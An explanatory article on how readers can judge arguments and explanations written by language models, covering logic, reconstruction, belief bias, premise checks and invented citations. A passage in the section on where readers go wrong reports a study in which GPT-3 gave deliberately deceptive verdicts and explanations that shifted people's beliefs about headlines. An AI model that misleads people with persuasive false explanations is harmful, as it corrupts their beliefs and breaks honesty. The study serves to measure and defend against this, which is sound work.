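# Judging Machine-Written Arguments and Explanations by Their Text

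## What a reader of an argument is judging

In logic and philosophy, an argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. People have studied how to tell good arguments from bad ones since at least Aristotle, and until recently only people wrote them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also write arguments in philosophy, proofs in mathematics and explanations in science. A reader of such a text can ask whether its reasoning is good, or who or what produced it. Logicians have a fairly settled vocabulary for judging reasoning, and hardly any of it concerns authors.

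The word "argument" also names the activity of exchanging reasons with other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes this activity from its product. This section is about the product, which a reader can examine on the page without the arguer present.

### Valid, sound and cogent

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. It is sound when it is valid and all its premises really are true. Here is a sound one:

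> All tigers are mammals.  
> No mammal breathes through gills.  
> Therefore, no tiger breathes through gills.

For an argument that is valid but not sound, take the toasters in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, here with slightly different wording:

> All toasters are made of gold.  
> Everything made of gold is a time machine.  
> Therefore, all toasters are time machines.

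Both premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. On the usual view, validity depends only on an argument's form. Any argument of the form "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is valid, whatever nouns replace the letters.

An invalid argument with a true conclusion is harder to spot:

> All whales live in water.  
> The narwhal lives in water.  
> Therefore, the narwhal is a whale.

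Every line is true, but the first two don't guarantee the third. If we replace "narwhal" with "herring", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false.

Validity and the truth of the premises need separate checks, as the encyclopedia's own example of a sound argument shows. It is the tiger argument above with scales in place of gills: tigers are mammals, no mammals have scales, so no tigers have scales. The inference is valid, but the second premise is false because pangolins are mammals and have scales. The argument is therefore unsound, even though its conclusion is true.

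Outside mathematics, most arguments are meant to show that a conclusion is probable, not certain. Such an argument is cogent when its premises are acceptable and make its conclusion probable. *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: most Greeks eat olives, Socrates is a Greek, therefore Socrates eats olives. (That entry requires true premises, while many logicians who study everyday reasoning require only premises that a reader has good reason to accept.) A cogent argument can have a false conclusion, since Socrates may have hated olives. It can also stop being cogent when new information arrives. If a friend reports that Socrates never touched an olive, the conclusion is no longer probable, although both premises still hold. In ordinary logic, adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid.

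A reader can ask whether an argument's premises would guarantee its conclusion and, if not, whether they make it likely. Textbooks often choose between these standards by asking whether the arguer intended a proof or only a good case. But the same sentence can be either, depending on how its words are used. "Dom Pérignon is a champagne, so it comes from France" is a proof for someone who uses "champagne" only for wine from the Champagne region, and a reasonable bet for someone who uses it for anything fizzy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry ends up recommending that readers stop classifying arguments by type and apply the standards directly. This advice suits machine-written text particularly well, because readers can follow it without settling the disputed question of whether a language model intends anything.

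### Arguments and explanations

Someone who argues gives reasons to believe that something is so, while someone who explains takes it as given and says why it is so. In a Sacramento State text on reasoning, Gregory Mayes gives the example of a dog that won't put any weight on its leg. This is a reason to think the leg is broken, but it doesn't explain how the leg broke.

Arguments and explanations are easy to confuse because English uses "because", "since", "so" and "thus" for both. The philosopher Trudy Govier collects cases that show the difference in eCampusOntario's *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*. Suppose that doctors are almost always right when they predict that a child will catch measles, and a doctor predicts that Susan will. The prediction supports a good argument that Susan will catch measles, but it doesn't explain why she will, because it won't make her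 ill. In another case, Smith sympathises with communism, Cuba is a communist state, and Smith's account of Cuba is biased. Citing Smith's sympathies to prove the bias is a poor, ad hominem argument, but if everyone already agrees that the account is biased, his sympathies may well explain why.

Some passages work both ways. Govier takes one from a 1971 report on cable television, which runs roughly as follows:

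> The public can still decide what cable television will become. Government has long regulated television, citizens can still get involved, no large commercial interests have grown up around cable, and it is not yet an established part of national life.

A reader who doubts the first sentence can treat the rest as evidence for it, while a reader who already accepts it can treat the same statements as causes of the situation it describes. In an argument, the conclusion normally gets its certainty from the premises, whereas in an explanation, the thing being explained is usually at least as well known as whatever explains it.

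Arguments and explanations need different tests, even when their words are identical. Philosophers disagree about who decides which one a passage is. Mayes, in Govier's account, thinks it depends on whether the arguer accepts or doubts the claim. Michel Dufour denies that the arguer has that authority. With a language model, it is simplest for readers to go by what they themselves doubt. But someone who explains an event presumes that it happened, and Govier notes that an audience can be lured into believing a claim merely because someone has offered to explain it. A reader who asks a chatbot why a policy failed and gets four plausible causes has not yet received any reason to think that it failed.

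### Four questions about one text

A reader can ask whether a written argument is sound, whether it persuades, whether its conclusion is true, and whether a machine wrote it. People often confuse these questions, although they are almost independent. The only logical link between any two of the answers is that a sound argument must have a true conclusion.

The syllogism about tigers and scales is persuasive enough to have served as a model argument, and its conclusion is true, but it is unsound. A language model did not write it, because elsewhere in the same entry the anonymous author states as fact that John Paul II lives at the Vatican, which dates the passage to 2005 or earlier. A chatbot can produce a sound argument by printing the three lines about tigers and gills, or an unsound one that will persuade nobody by printing the three lines about toasters.

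Mathematics offers more serious examples. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. The next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company withdrew three of them after a sign error was found in a proof, and revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair the proof. Where a repair succeeded without changing the theorem, the first version had been an unsound argument for a true conclusion. The withdrawn theorems may be true or false. Finding a flaw in an argument removes that argument's support for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

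A sound argument can also fail to persuade simply because people can't follow it or haven't seen it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of modern physics, rests on a firm mathematical footing. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. If the proof is correct, it is a sound argument that has so far persuaded almost no one.

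An unsound argument can, for a time, persuade even the human expert who wrote it. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson claimed to show that the Peano axioms, a standard foundation for arithmetic, contradict one another, a conclusion that nearly all mathematicians take to be false. Klowden and Tao (2026) recall in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that critics pointed out a subtle flaw, and that Nelson readily accepted it and withdrew the claim.

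The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* makes a similar distinction between logic, which deals with how well an argument justifies its conclusion, and rhetoric, which deals with how well it moves an audience. How closely justification and persuasion are related is partly an empirical question, and the evidence the encyclopedia reviews is mixed. Good arguments often persuade people in laboratory settings. But several researchers have found that arguments change few minds about political, religious and moral convictions that people regard as part of who they are, though others dispute how the field has interpreted those results.

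### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a senator got her idea from a dream, and a listener decides, without looking at her reasons, that something must be wrong with them. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that an argument's soundness depends only on whether it is valid and its premises are true, not on who advances it or why. Calling a proof wrong merely because a language model wrote it is the same mistake. Some textbook definitions also count it as a genetic fallacy to call the proof right because the model has solved famous problems.

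The origin of a belief can still bear on whether it is true, and much of Klement's paper consists of cases in which it does. Suppose that someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat, in daylight, from a few feet away. Beliefs that people form in this way are almost always true, so the origin of this one is a good reason to think that there is a cat on the mat. This reasoning is cogent, and the reliability of eyesight is one of its premises. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, borrows an example from Larry Wright in which a clunking noise both causes and justifies a driver's belief that the car needs servicing.

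A bad source is weaker evidence against a belief than a good source is for it. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one removes a reason for holding it but doesn't show that it is false. Klement argues that a source would have to be wrong much more often than right to show that, and he thinks such sources are rare. He allows an exception for an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction. This exception is broader than it looks, because a source with no contact with the facts is almost certainly wrong whenever a question has thousands of possible answers, as with a date or a page reference.

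Calling an appeal to a text's source a "genetic fallacy" therefore doesn't settle whether "a language model wrote this" is evidence about the text. That depends on how often such models are right about the subject. It also depends on whether readers who have already worked through the argument can still learn anything from knowing its source, which is disputed.

### What is new about language-model text

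Although people have always been able to write bad arguments in good prose, writing something that looked like competent reasoning used to require competence, or at least a lot of time, and people who spent that time had usually followed the steps. Klowden and Tao describe how people can now use AI to mass-produce proofs and scientific or philosophical theories with far less human oversight than before, so the form of a text is a poorer guide to the thinking behind it. A machine-written proof can look perfect and still contain a mistake that any mathematics student would have learned early to avoid. Klowden and Tao give the example of a proof asserting that all odd numbers are prime.

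Such blunders are no reason to dismiss the systems. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao thought that deep conjectures were still beyond a fully autonomous AI, but that judgement seems to have become outdated within about half a year. For its October release, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI gave roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. It published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, a success rate of about 9 per cent if every result holds up. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count at least three results that would be of Fields Medal level, the top rank in mathematics. Of the results, 42 per cent also had a complete proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows explicit rules.

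The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Checking is much slower. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result, and that many of the manuscripts came out with no independent verification. A human mathematician who publishes a proof has ordinarily gone through it line by line and can answer questions about it, but the reader of one of these manuscripts may be the first person to go through it that closely.

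## Reconstructing the argument and testing its inference

Ordinary prose rarely sets out premises and conclusion in order, so a reader who wants to check an argument step by step usually has to rewrite it first. Logicians call this reconstruction. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu et al., 2026) describes it as extracting all the premises, including unstated ones, and laying out how they lead to the conclusion.

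A short argument about ethics shows how this works. According to a thesis that philosophers usually credit to David Hume, no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. Here is a supposed counterexample, lightly reworded, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

> 1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline".
> 2. Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are all true.
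> 3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the accompanying text, premise 1 only reports what somebody believes and premise 2 only reports whether her beliefs are true, while line 3 is a moral claim. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated several critiques of this argument. Two of them open, in nearly the same words, with the claim that the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought". One then attributes the problem to premise 1, because that premise already contains an "ought". The other attributes it to premise 2, and only this critique works.

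### Finding the conclusion and the stated premises

The conclusion is the claim the author wants the reader to accept. It can come anywhere in the text, and sometimes the author never states it.

The Aunt Dahlia text has an argument inside an argument. The numbered lines conclude that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, but their author doesn't care whom Bertie marries. The main argument is this one:

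> The three-line argument is valid.  
> Both of its premises are descriptive.  
> Its conclusion is moral.  
> Therefore, a moral conclusion can follow from purely descriptive premises.

A critic who mistakes line 3 for the main conclusion might object that Aunt Dahlia is a poor judge of marriages. The author can agree, since validity doesn't require true premises. Such misreadings are common even among experts. When Cooper and colleagues compared their ratings, the hardest disagreements to settle were mostly about interpretation, including what conclusion a text was meant to support.

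The next step is to list the stated premises, one claim per line, without the rhetoric and repetition. Ryu and colleagues say the list should represent each premise accurately and include everything the conclusion needs and nothing more. A common mistake is to state a premise more generally than the author did. In their example, "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "all medicines reduce cold symptoms", which is much easier to attack.

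### Supplying unstated premises

Most arguments leave some premises unstated. Ryu and colleagues used software to reconstruct 3,175 arguments, and on average about 41 per cent of the premises in a reconstruction were unstated. The share was 42 to 52 per cent in human-written arguments from debating handbooks, a debate website and newspaper columns, and 36 to 38 per cent in arguments by GPT-5 models. If the software's counts are right, machine-written arguments are slightly more explicit than human ones, though they still leave many premises for the reader to supply.

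A reader can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Suppose someone argues that a city should ban electric scooters because they injured three people last month. The added premise would be "if scooters injured three people last month, the city should ban them". This is safe but not very informative, because it only repeats that the arguer thinks the conclusion follows. A reader learns more from a general premise that can be judged separately. "The city should ban any vehicle that injures three people in a month" would make the argument valid, but it would also ban cars, and the arguer surely doesn't believe it. Under the principle of charity, the reader should look for the most plausible premise that still supports the conclusion, perhaps that the city should ban vehicles whose dangers far outweigh their usefulness. With that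 premise, the argument also needs a claim about how useful scooters are, which the arguer hasn't offered.

Charity matters because refuting a silly version of an argument does not refute the sensible version. But a reader can be too charitable. The inference "if it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; therefore it is snowing" would become valid if the reader added "if it is cold, it is snowing", but the addition would hide the arguer's mistake. Machine-written text adds a further risk, because an expert who already knows a good objection can easily read it into a vague paragraph that only hints at it. Cooper and colleagues noticed that language models sometimes seem to make a correct point by accident and then show that they have misunderstood it.

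The Aunt Dahlia text has two unstated premises. The numbered lines rely on the principle that if the sentence "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is true, then Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Hardly anyone would object to that. The main argument relies on the much less obvious premise that calling a person's beliefs true is a purely descriptive claim, whatever the beliefs are about.

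### Fixing the meaning of key terms

An argument equivocates when it uses a word in two senses but the inference only works if the word keeps one sense. An example is "Every law has a lawgiver, gravity is a law, therefore gravity has a lawgiver." The reader can test for this by replacing the word with the same definition everywhere it appears. If "law" means a rule that somebody enacted, gravity isn't a law. If it means a regularity in nature, there is no longer any reason to think every law has a lawgiver.

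The critique of premise 1 equivocates on "contains". Premise 1 contains the word "ought", but inside quotation marks, as part of a sentence that Aunt Dahlia believes. Philosophers say the premise mentions the sentence without using it. Bertie's valet Jeeves could confirm premise 1 by asking her, whatever he thought of the match. The critique would succeed only if premise 1 contained the claim that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

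Premise 2 is easier to overlook because it doesn't contain the word "ought". But someone who says that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is also saying that her moral beliefs are true. According to the successful critique, the argument is valid only if premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

### Looking for a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails

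One such case, even an imaginary one, shows that an argument is invalid. To find one for the numbered argument, the reader would have to imagine that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie has no such duty. But if he has no such duty, her belief is false, so the case contradicts itself. The argument is therefore valid, as both critiques accept.

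The same method also shows that the moral content is in premise 2. Premise 1 alone gives no moral conclusion, since a case where Aunt Dahlia is wrong is a counterexample. We can also imagine two situations that are alike in every non-moral respect, including everything in Aunt Dahlia's head, but where Bertie ought to marry Madeline in only one. Premise 1 is true in both situations, while premise 2 can be true only in the one where Bertie has the duty.

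*Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, describes a formal version of this test. Roughly, Russell counts a set of sentences as descriptive if changing only the moral facts can never change whether they are true. She applies this to the premises as a set, which helps with an objection to the successful critique. The objection is that premise 2 would have no moral consequences if Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about horses, so it seems odd to call it a moral claim. Together with premise 1, though, it does have moral consequences.

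A defender of the argument might still reply that a claim about truth is different from a claim about Bertie's duties. Pigden (2026) considers two views of truth in a conference talk on an argument of this kind, which he attributes to Nelson. If calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it, the argument is valid but its premises already contain "ought". If a person can call a sentence true without officially knowing what it means, the argument is invalid until someone adds another premise, which also contains "ought".

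### Trying the same form on another subject

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something absurd. To find out, the reader keeps the form and changes the subject:

> One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is "It will rain in London tomorrow".  
> Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are all true.  
> Therefore, it will rain in London tomorrow.

Premise 2, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, is obviously a claim about the weather as well as about her. In the original argument, it is partly a claim about morality. If the premise only described Aunt Dahlia as she is today, we could deduce tomorrow's weather from facts about today. Replacing the quoted belief with one about prime numbers would then let us deduce theorems from psychology.

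The test also refutes the critique of premise 1. If reporting a belief meant asserting it, "Smith believes that the Earth is flat" would be a false statement about the Earth.

A parallel only counts against an argument if it keeps whatever the original relied on, so the arguer can answer by pointing to a relevant difference. Even a decisive parallel leaves open whether the conclusion is true. In this case, the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior gave a better argument for the conclusion in 1960. He started from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this either-or sentence is moral, a moral claim has followed from a descriptive one. If it isn't moral, then combining it with the descriptive premise that tea-drinking is not common in England lets us infer the moral claim that all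 New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, the simple version of Hume's thesis is false. Philosophers have since worked on better versions. Pigden's relies on the fact that the first inference would be just as valid if "ought to be shot" were replaced with "are hedgehogs".

### How experts and a language model rated the two critiques

Three experts scored both critiques from 0 to 1. They gave the critique of premise 1 overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. All three gave it full marks for clarity and for targeting a point the whole argument depends on, so they marked it down for being wrong. They gave the critique of premise 2 overall scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

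Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in May 2025, gave the critique of premise 1 an overall score of 0.9. In its written reasoning, the model correctly noted that premise 1 describes a belief about what Bertie ought to do, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". This confuses mentioning a sentence with using it. The model called the supposed flaw a well-known fallacy, but its written reasoning included no check of whether anything moral follows from premise 1 alone. It mentioned premise 2 in the opening summary but did not use it to reach the verdict.

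Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest errors on their dataset, but they consider it a typical kind of error, because the model reached a wrong answer with little reasoning. Putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures. Newer models may well rate this pair correctly, but the example and its ratings are now public, so a correct rating wouldn't be strong evidence that they can judge an unfamiliar argument.

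### Arguments that claim only to make a conclusion probable

Looking for a counterexample is too strict a test for most everyday arguments, because the people who make them already admit that the conclusion might be false. The philosopher Douglas Walton instead catalogued common patterns of argument, which he called schemes, and gave each a list of critical questions. Ryu and colleagues count 60 schemes in the catalogue he published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008.

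*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates two argument schemes with examples about sunscreen. In the first, someone who went without sunscreen yesterday and was fine tells a friend not to bother today. This is an argument from analogy, so the friend should ask whether the weather will be similar, whether they will spend as long in the sun and whether their skin is alike. In the second, someone says that sunscreen is unnecessary in May because Dr Smith said so. This is an argument from expert opinion, and questions to ask include whether Dr Smith is an expert on skin, what exactly he said, whether other experts agree and whether the claim fits the known evidence about the sun in May. A bad answer to any of these questions weakens the argument, but the reader can't tell from the scheme by how much.

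The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford try to measure this with probabilities in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). They start from the fact that many textbook fallacies have the same form as perfectly good arguments. "Nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they exist" is an argument from ignorance. So is "tests have found no side effects, so the drug is safe", which can be a good reason to take the drug. For Hahn and Oaksford, the difference lies in how far the evidence should change a reader's beliefs, which Bayes' theorem gives. Write S for "the drug is safe" and N for "the tests found nothing":

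> P(S | N) = P(N | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(N | S) × P(S) + P(N | not S) × P(not S)]

Suppose a reader starts out undecided about whether a drug is safe, so P(S) is 0.5, and the tests raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe drugs. If the tests catch 90 per cent of unsafe drugs, finding nothing raises the probability that the drug is safe to about 0.90. If they catch only 10 per cent, the probability rises to about 0.51, and the argument is nearly worthless. When a chatbot writes that no study has found any harm, the reader therefore needs to know how many studies looked for harm and how likely they were to detect it.

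The theorem is hard to apply because nobody has measured most of the probabilities that everyday arguments depend on. Two readers with different starting beliefs can also apply it correctly and still disagree about the conclusion. Critical questions are useful even to someone who prefers Hahn and Oaksford's theory, because they help readers estimate the probabilities. For example, asking whether other experts agree with Dr Smith is a way of estimating how likely he would be to say this if it were false.

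### Where readers go wrong

People often judge an inference by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and the classic study is *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), by Evans, Barston and Pollard. They asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises, and varied both the logic and the believability of the conclusions. Across their experiments, people accepted these shares of the arguments:

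| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

One of the invalid arguments with a believable conclusion goes like this: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but the premises could also be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and then the conclusion would be false. The mistake is obvious when the same form is used with different terms: no dogs are cats, some animals are cats, therefore some dogs are not animals.

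The table suggests why this trick works. People accepted only one in ten invalid arguments when the conclusion was absurd, so readers should be most alert to a flaw in a plausible argument when they rewrite it in the same form with an absurd conclusion. The table also suggests that the trick is worth using when the reader already agrees with the text.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to bad reasoning by a language model. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then could change their ratings after receiving feedback from an AI system. Some saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. A wrong verdict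 alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72.

The researchers also checked whether each reason was logically valid, meaning that it would guarantee the verdict if true. People believed false headlines less when the misleading reason was invalid (a coefficient of −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. So bad logic seems to make a deceptive explanation less persuasive, at least sometimes. It is less clear whether readers notice the bad logic, because the researchers didn't ask them to identify it. The study also used only 28 headlines, and the invalid reasons may have been less convincing in other ways. The published conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language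 Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), again reports that invalid explanations are less credible.

People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. The trivia half of the study needs some caution because at least one example printed in the 2024 paper has its labels reversed. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

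Practice at reconstruction seems to help. Simon Cullen and colleagues tested this at Princeton in *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (2018). First-year students in a seminar spent a semester drawing argument maps of passages from philosophical texts. These maps are diagrams in which lines connect each claim to the reasons for it. The students answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test before and after the course. Their scores improved by about 0.7 of a standard deviation more than those of a comparison group, which is a large effect for a single course. But students were not assigned to the seminar at random, and the seminar also gave them small-group teaching and a lot of feedback, so the maps may not account for all of the improvement.

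### How well language models reconstruct arguments

A reader can also ask a language model to do the reconstruction. Ryu and colleagues built software that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this. The model drafts the premises and conclusion and translates them into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the conclusion follows. The model then translates the result back into English and compares it with the original text. If the logic or the match is poor, the model tries again.

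When only prompted for a reconstruction, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting produced a valid one 81 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning did so 59 per cent of the time. The software scored 100 per cent because it keeps revising until the logic passes. Staying faithful to the text is harder. An older version of the software also scored 100 per cent for validity, but its reconstructions were judged more faithful in only 21 per cent of the head-to-head comparisons that had a winner. It tended to turn arguments for a probable conclusion into supposed proofs. GPT-5.2, using only a prompt, won 49 per cent of its comparisons with the new software, which makes them about equal. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that ran the software. In a check against human judgement, its verdicts were right 89.5 per cent of the time.

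*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on arguments from encyclopedia articles on ethics. The models had to recover the conclusion from the premises, or the premises from the conclusion. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's claims that were right with the share of the right claims it found, ranged from 0.39 to 0.51 out of 1. Much of the shortfall came from the instructions. Models often listed three to six conclusions where the answer key had one, and telling them how many premises to find raised scores considerably. In follow-up tests, each of five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 under its best conditions.

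These scores are hard to interpret. The grader was another language model, which agreed only moderately with a human rater (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One model also wrote the entire answer key, and no human experts took the test for comparison. Removing the source passage barely lowered the scores and often raised them, so the models evidently knew these famous arguments already. A reader who asks for a reconstruction of an unusual version of a famous argument should therefore check that the model hasn't returned the textbook version.

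Finding the right critical questions was even harder for the models from 2024 and early 2025 that Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested. When eleven models were given passages from political debates and online discussions, only about 56 per cent of the best model's questions could challenge an argument, though the scoring method probably missed some good ones. Half of the questions from two of the models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence a speaker provides for a claim. The researchers also had models label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. Two human annotators had agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.54 on this task, but no model's agreement with the human labels exceeded 0.1.

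## Checking premises from the page

A reader who is satisfied with an argument's inference still has to check its premises. Some take a moment to check, while others would take a laboratory. Suppose a town council asks a chatbot about new LED street lights, and the answer includes these lines:

> 1. A lamp that gives the same light for less power is more efficient.  
> 2. People need street lights mainly at night.  
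> 3. The town's 4,000 street lamps each burn for 4,000 hours a year, and each new lamp would draw 100 watts less, so the town would save 1.6 million kilowatt-hours a year.  
> 4. Crime did not rise in towns that switched to LEDs (Harper 2024).  
> 5. At equal brightness, bluish LED light suppresses the hormone melatonin more than the orange light of sodium lamps does.  
> 6. I walked down Mill Lane, where the council is trying out the new lamps, and could read a newspaper there.

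The town and Harper are imaginary, but most arguments about practical matters mix premises in this way.

Line 1 is true because of what "efficient" means, so anyone who knows the word can accept it without looking anything up. But it contains no information about the town, so if an author seems to derive a fact about the town from it alone, a word has probably changed meaning during the argument.

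Line 2 is common knowledge, so readers can check it against their own memory. This works less well for sweeping statements, because a single exception makes them false and readers may not remember it. The encyclopedia's premise that no mammals have scales probably looked like common knowledge too. If the conclusion depends on a sweeping statement, it is worth searching for exceptions.

Line 3 is partly a calculation. The reader can confirm that 4,000 lamps saving 100 watts each save 400 kilowatts, which over 4,000 hours is 1.6 million kilowatt-hours. The 4,000 hours are plausible, since it is dark for about half of the 8,760 hours in a year. But the reader would need the council's records to check how many lamps the town has and how much power they use.

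Line 4 relies on a citation. From the page alone, a reader can judge whether a paper like Harper's could support the claim, but not whether the paper exists or what Harper found. Most readers understand line 5, but they need a specialist or the research literature to check whether it is true.

Line 6 reports an event that only the author could vouch for. A reader could take a newspaper to Mill Lane, but that would test the lamps, not whether the event happened. A chatbot can't have gone for a walk, so the story here is either invented or taken from someone else. Reports of experiments in scientific papers are also premises of this kind.

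A premise's kind can depend on the reader. A sleep researcher may know line 5 as well as everyone else knows line 2.

### Checks that need only the page

A reader can compare passages with each other. If the chatbot writes at the top that the lamps last 25 years and later budgets for replacing them every ten, there is a mistake, although the reader can't tell which figure is wrong. Agreement between passages is much weaker evidence that they are correct, because an author can easily repeat the same mistake.

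Rough arithmetic catches numbers that are wildly wrong. Suppose the chatbot adds that the electricity saved would power a million homes. The 1.6 million kilowatt-hours saved each year would give each home 1.6 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a kettle for about half an hour.

Units can expose a wrong formula. If an author claims that an object falls a distance of ½gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, the reader can multiply metres per second squared by seconds and get metres per second, which is a unit of speed, not distance. The correct formula, ½gt², gives metres. But this check would not catch a missing ½, because a plain number has no units.

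Testing a claim on a special or extreme case also helps. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026), Kubsch imagines a student who asks a chatbot why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. One possible answer, citing the work-energy theorem, is that gravity dissipates a little of the ball's energy on each ascent. To test this without the effects of the floor and the air, a reader can imagine throwing a ball straight up in a vacuum and catching it. If the answer were right, the ball would return to the hand more slowly than it left. But gravity speeds the ball up on the way down by exactly as much as it slowed it on the way up. The bouncing ball instead loses energy when it deforms against the floor, which produces heat and sound.

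A reader needs to know some mechanics to finish that test. Kubsch advises anyone who can't finish it to leave the claim open and ask someone who can check it, instead of judging it by its technical vocabulary.

Finally, the reader can ask whether the cited source is the right kind for the claim. A 2019 survey can't show what people thought in 2023, and a study of mice can't show what patients prefer. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, point out that "supported by the source" covers several relationships. Their example is a fictional company report that gives total revenue as $847.2 million. An answer that repeats the figure is a quotation, and "over $847 million" is a harmless paraphrase. An answer that says the company is doing well needs a premise that isn't in the report, about what counts as doing well. A reader can often spot the missing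 premise from the wording alone.

### Citations

Readers cannot reliably tell whether a reference is real by looking at it. Academic references follow a rigid format, and *GhostCite* (2026) notes that language models can imitate it so well that invented references look the same as real ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that invented references often pair a real researcher with a fictitious title, so a real author's name doesn't show that the paper exists. In other cases the paper exists but the model gets the year, the journal or the authors wrong.

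The share of references that are invented depends on whether a person has had a chance to remove them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some genuine references don't match any database, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase. By August 2025, invented references made up 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of all references in three large collections of papers, and 1.9 per cent in SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science, law and the humanities. They projected about 147,000 invented references across the four collections for 2025.

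Invented references are mostly scattered thinly through papers that otherwise look normal. Editors and reviewers don't reliably catch them. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to their published versions, 85 per cent of the invented references were still there.

The rates are much higher in text that nobody has edited. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature. In those proposals, 44.5 per cent of the references were fabricated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in which rates ranged from 14 to 95 per cent.

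Models that search the web do better. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten such systems cited. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 per cent of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. Most of these pages probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete. Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1 per cent.

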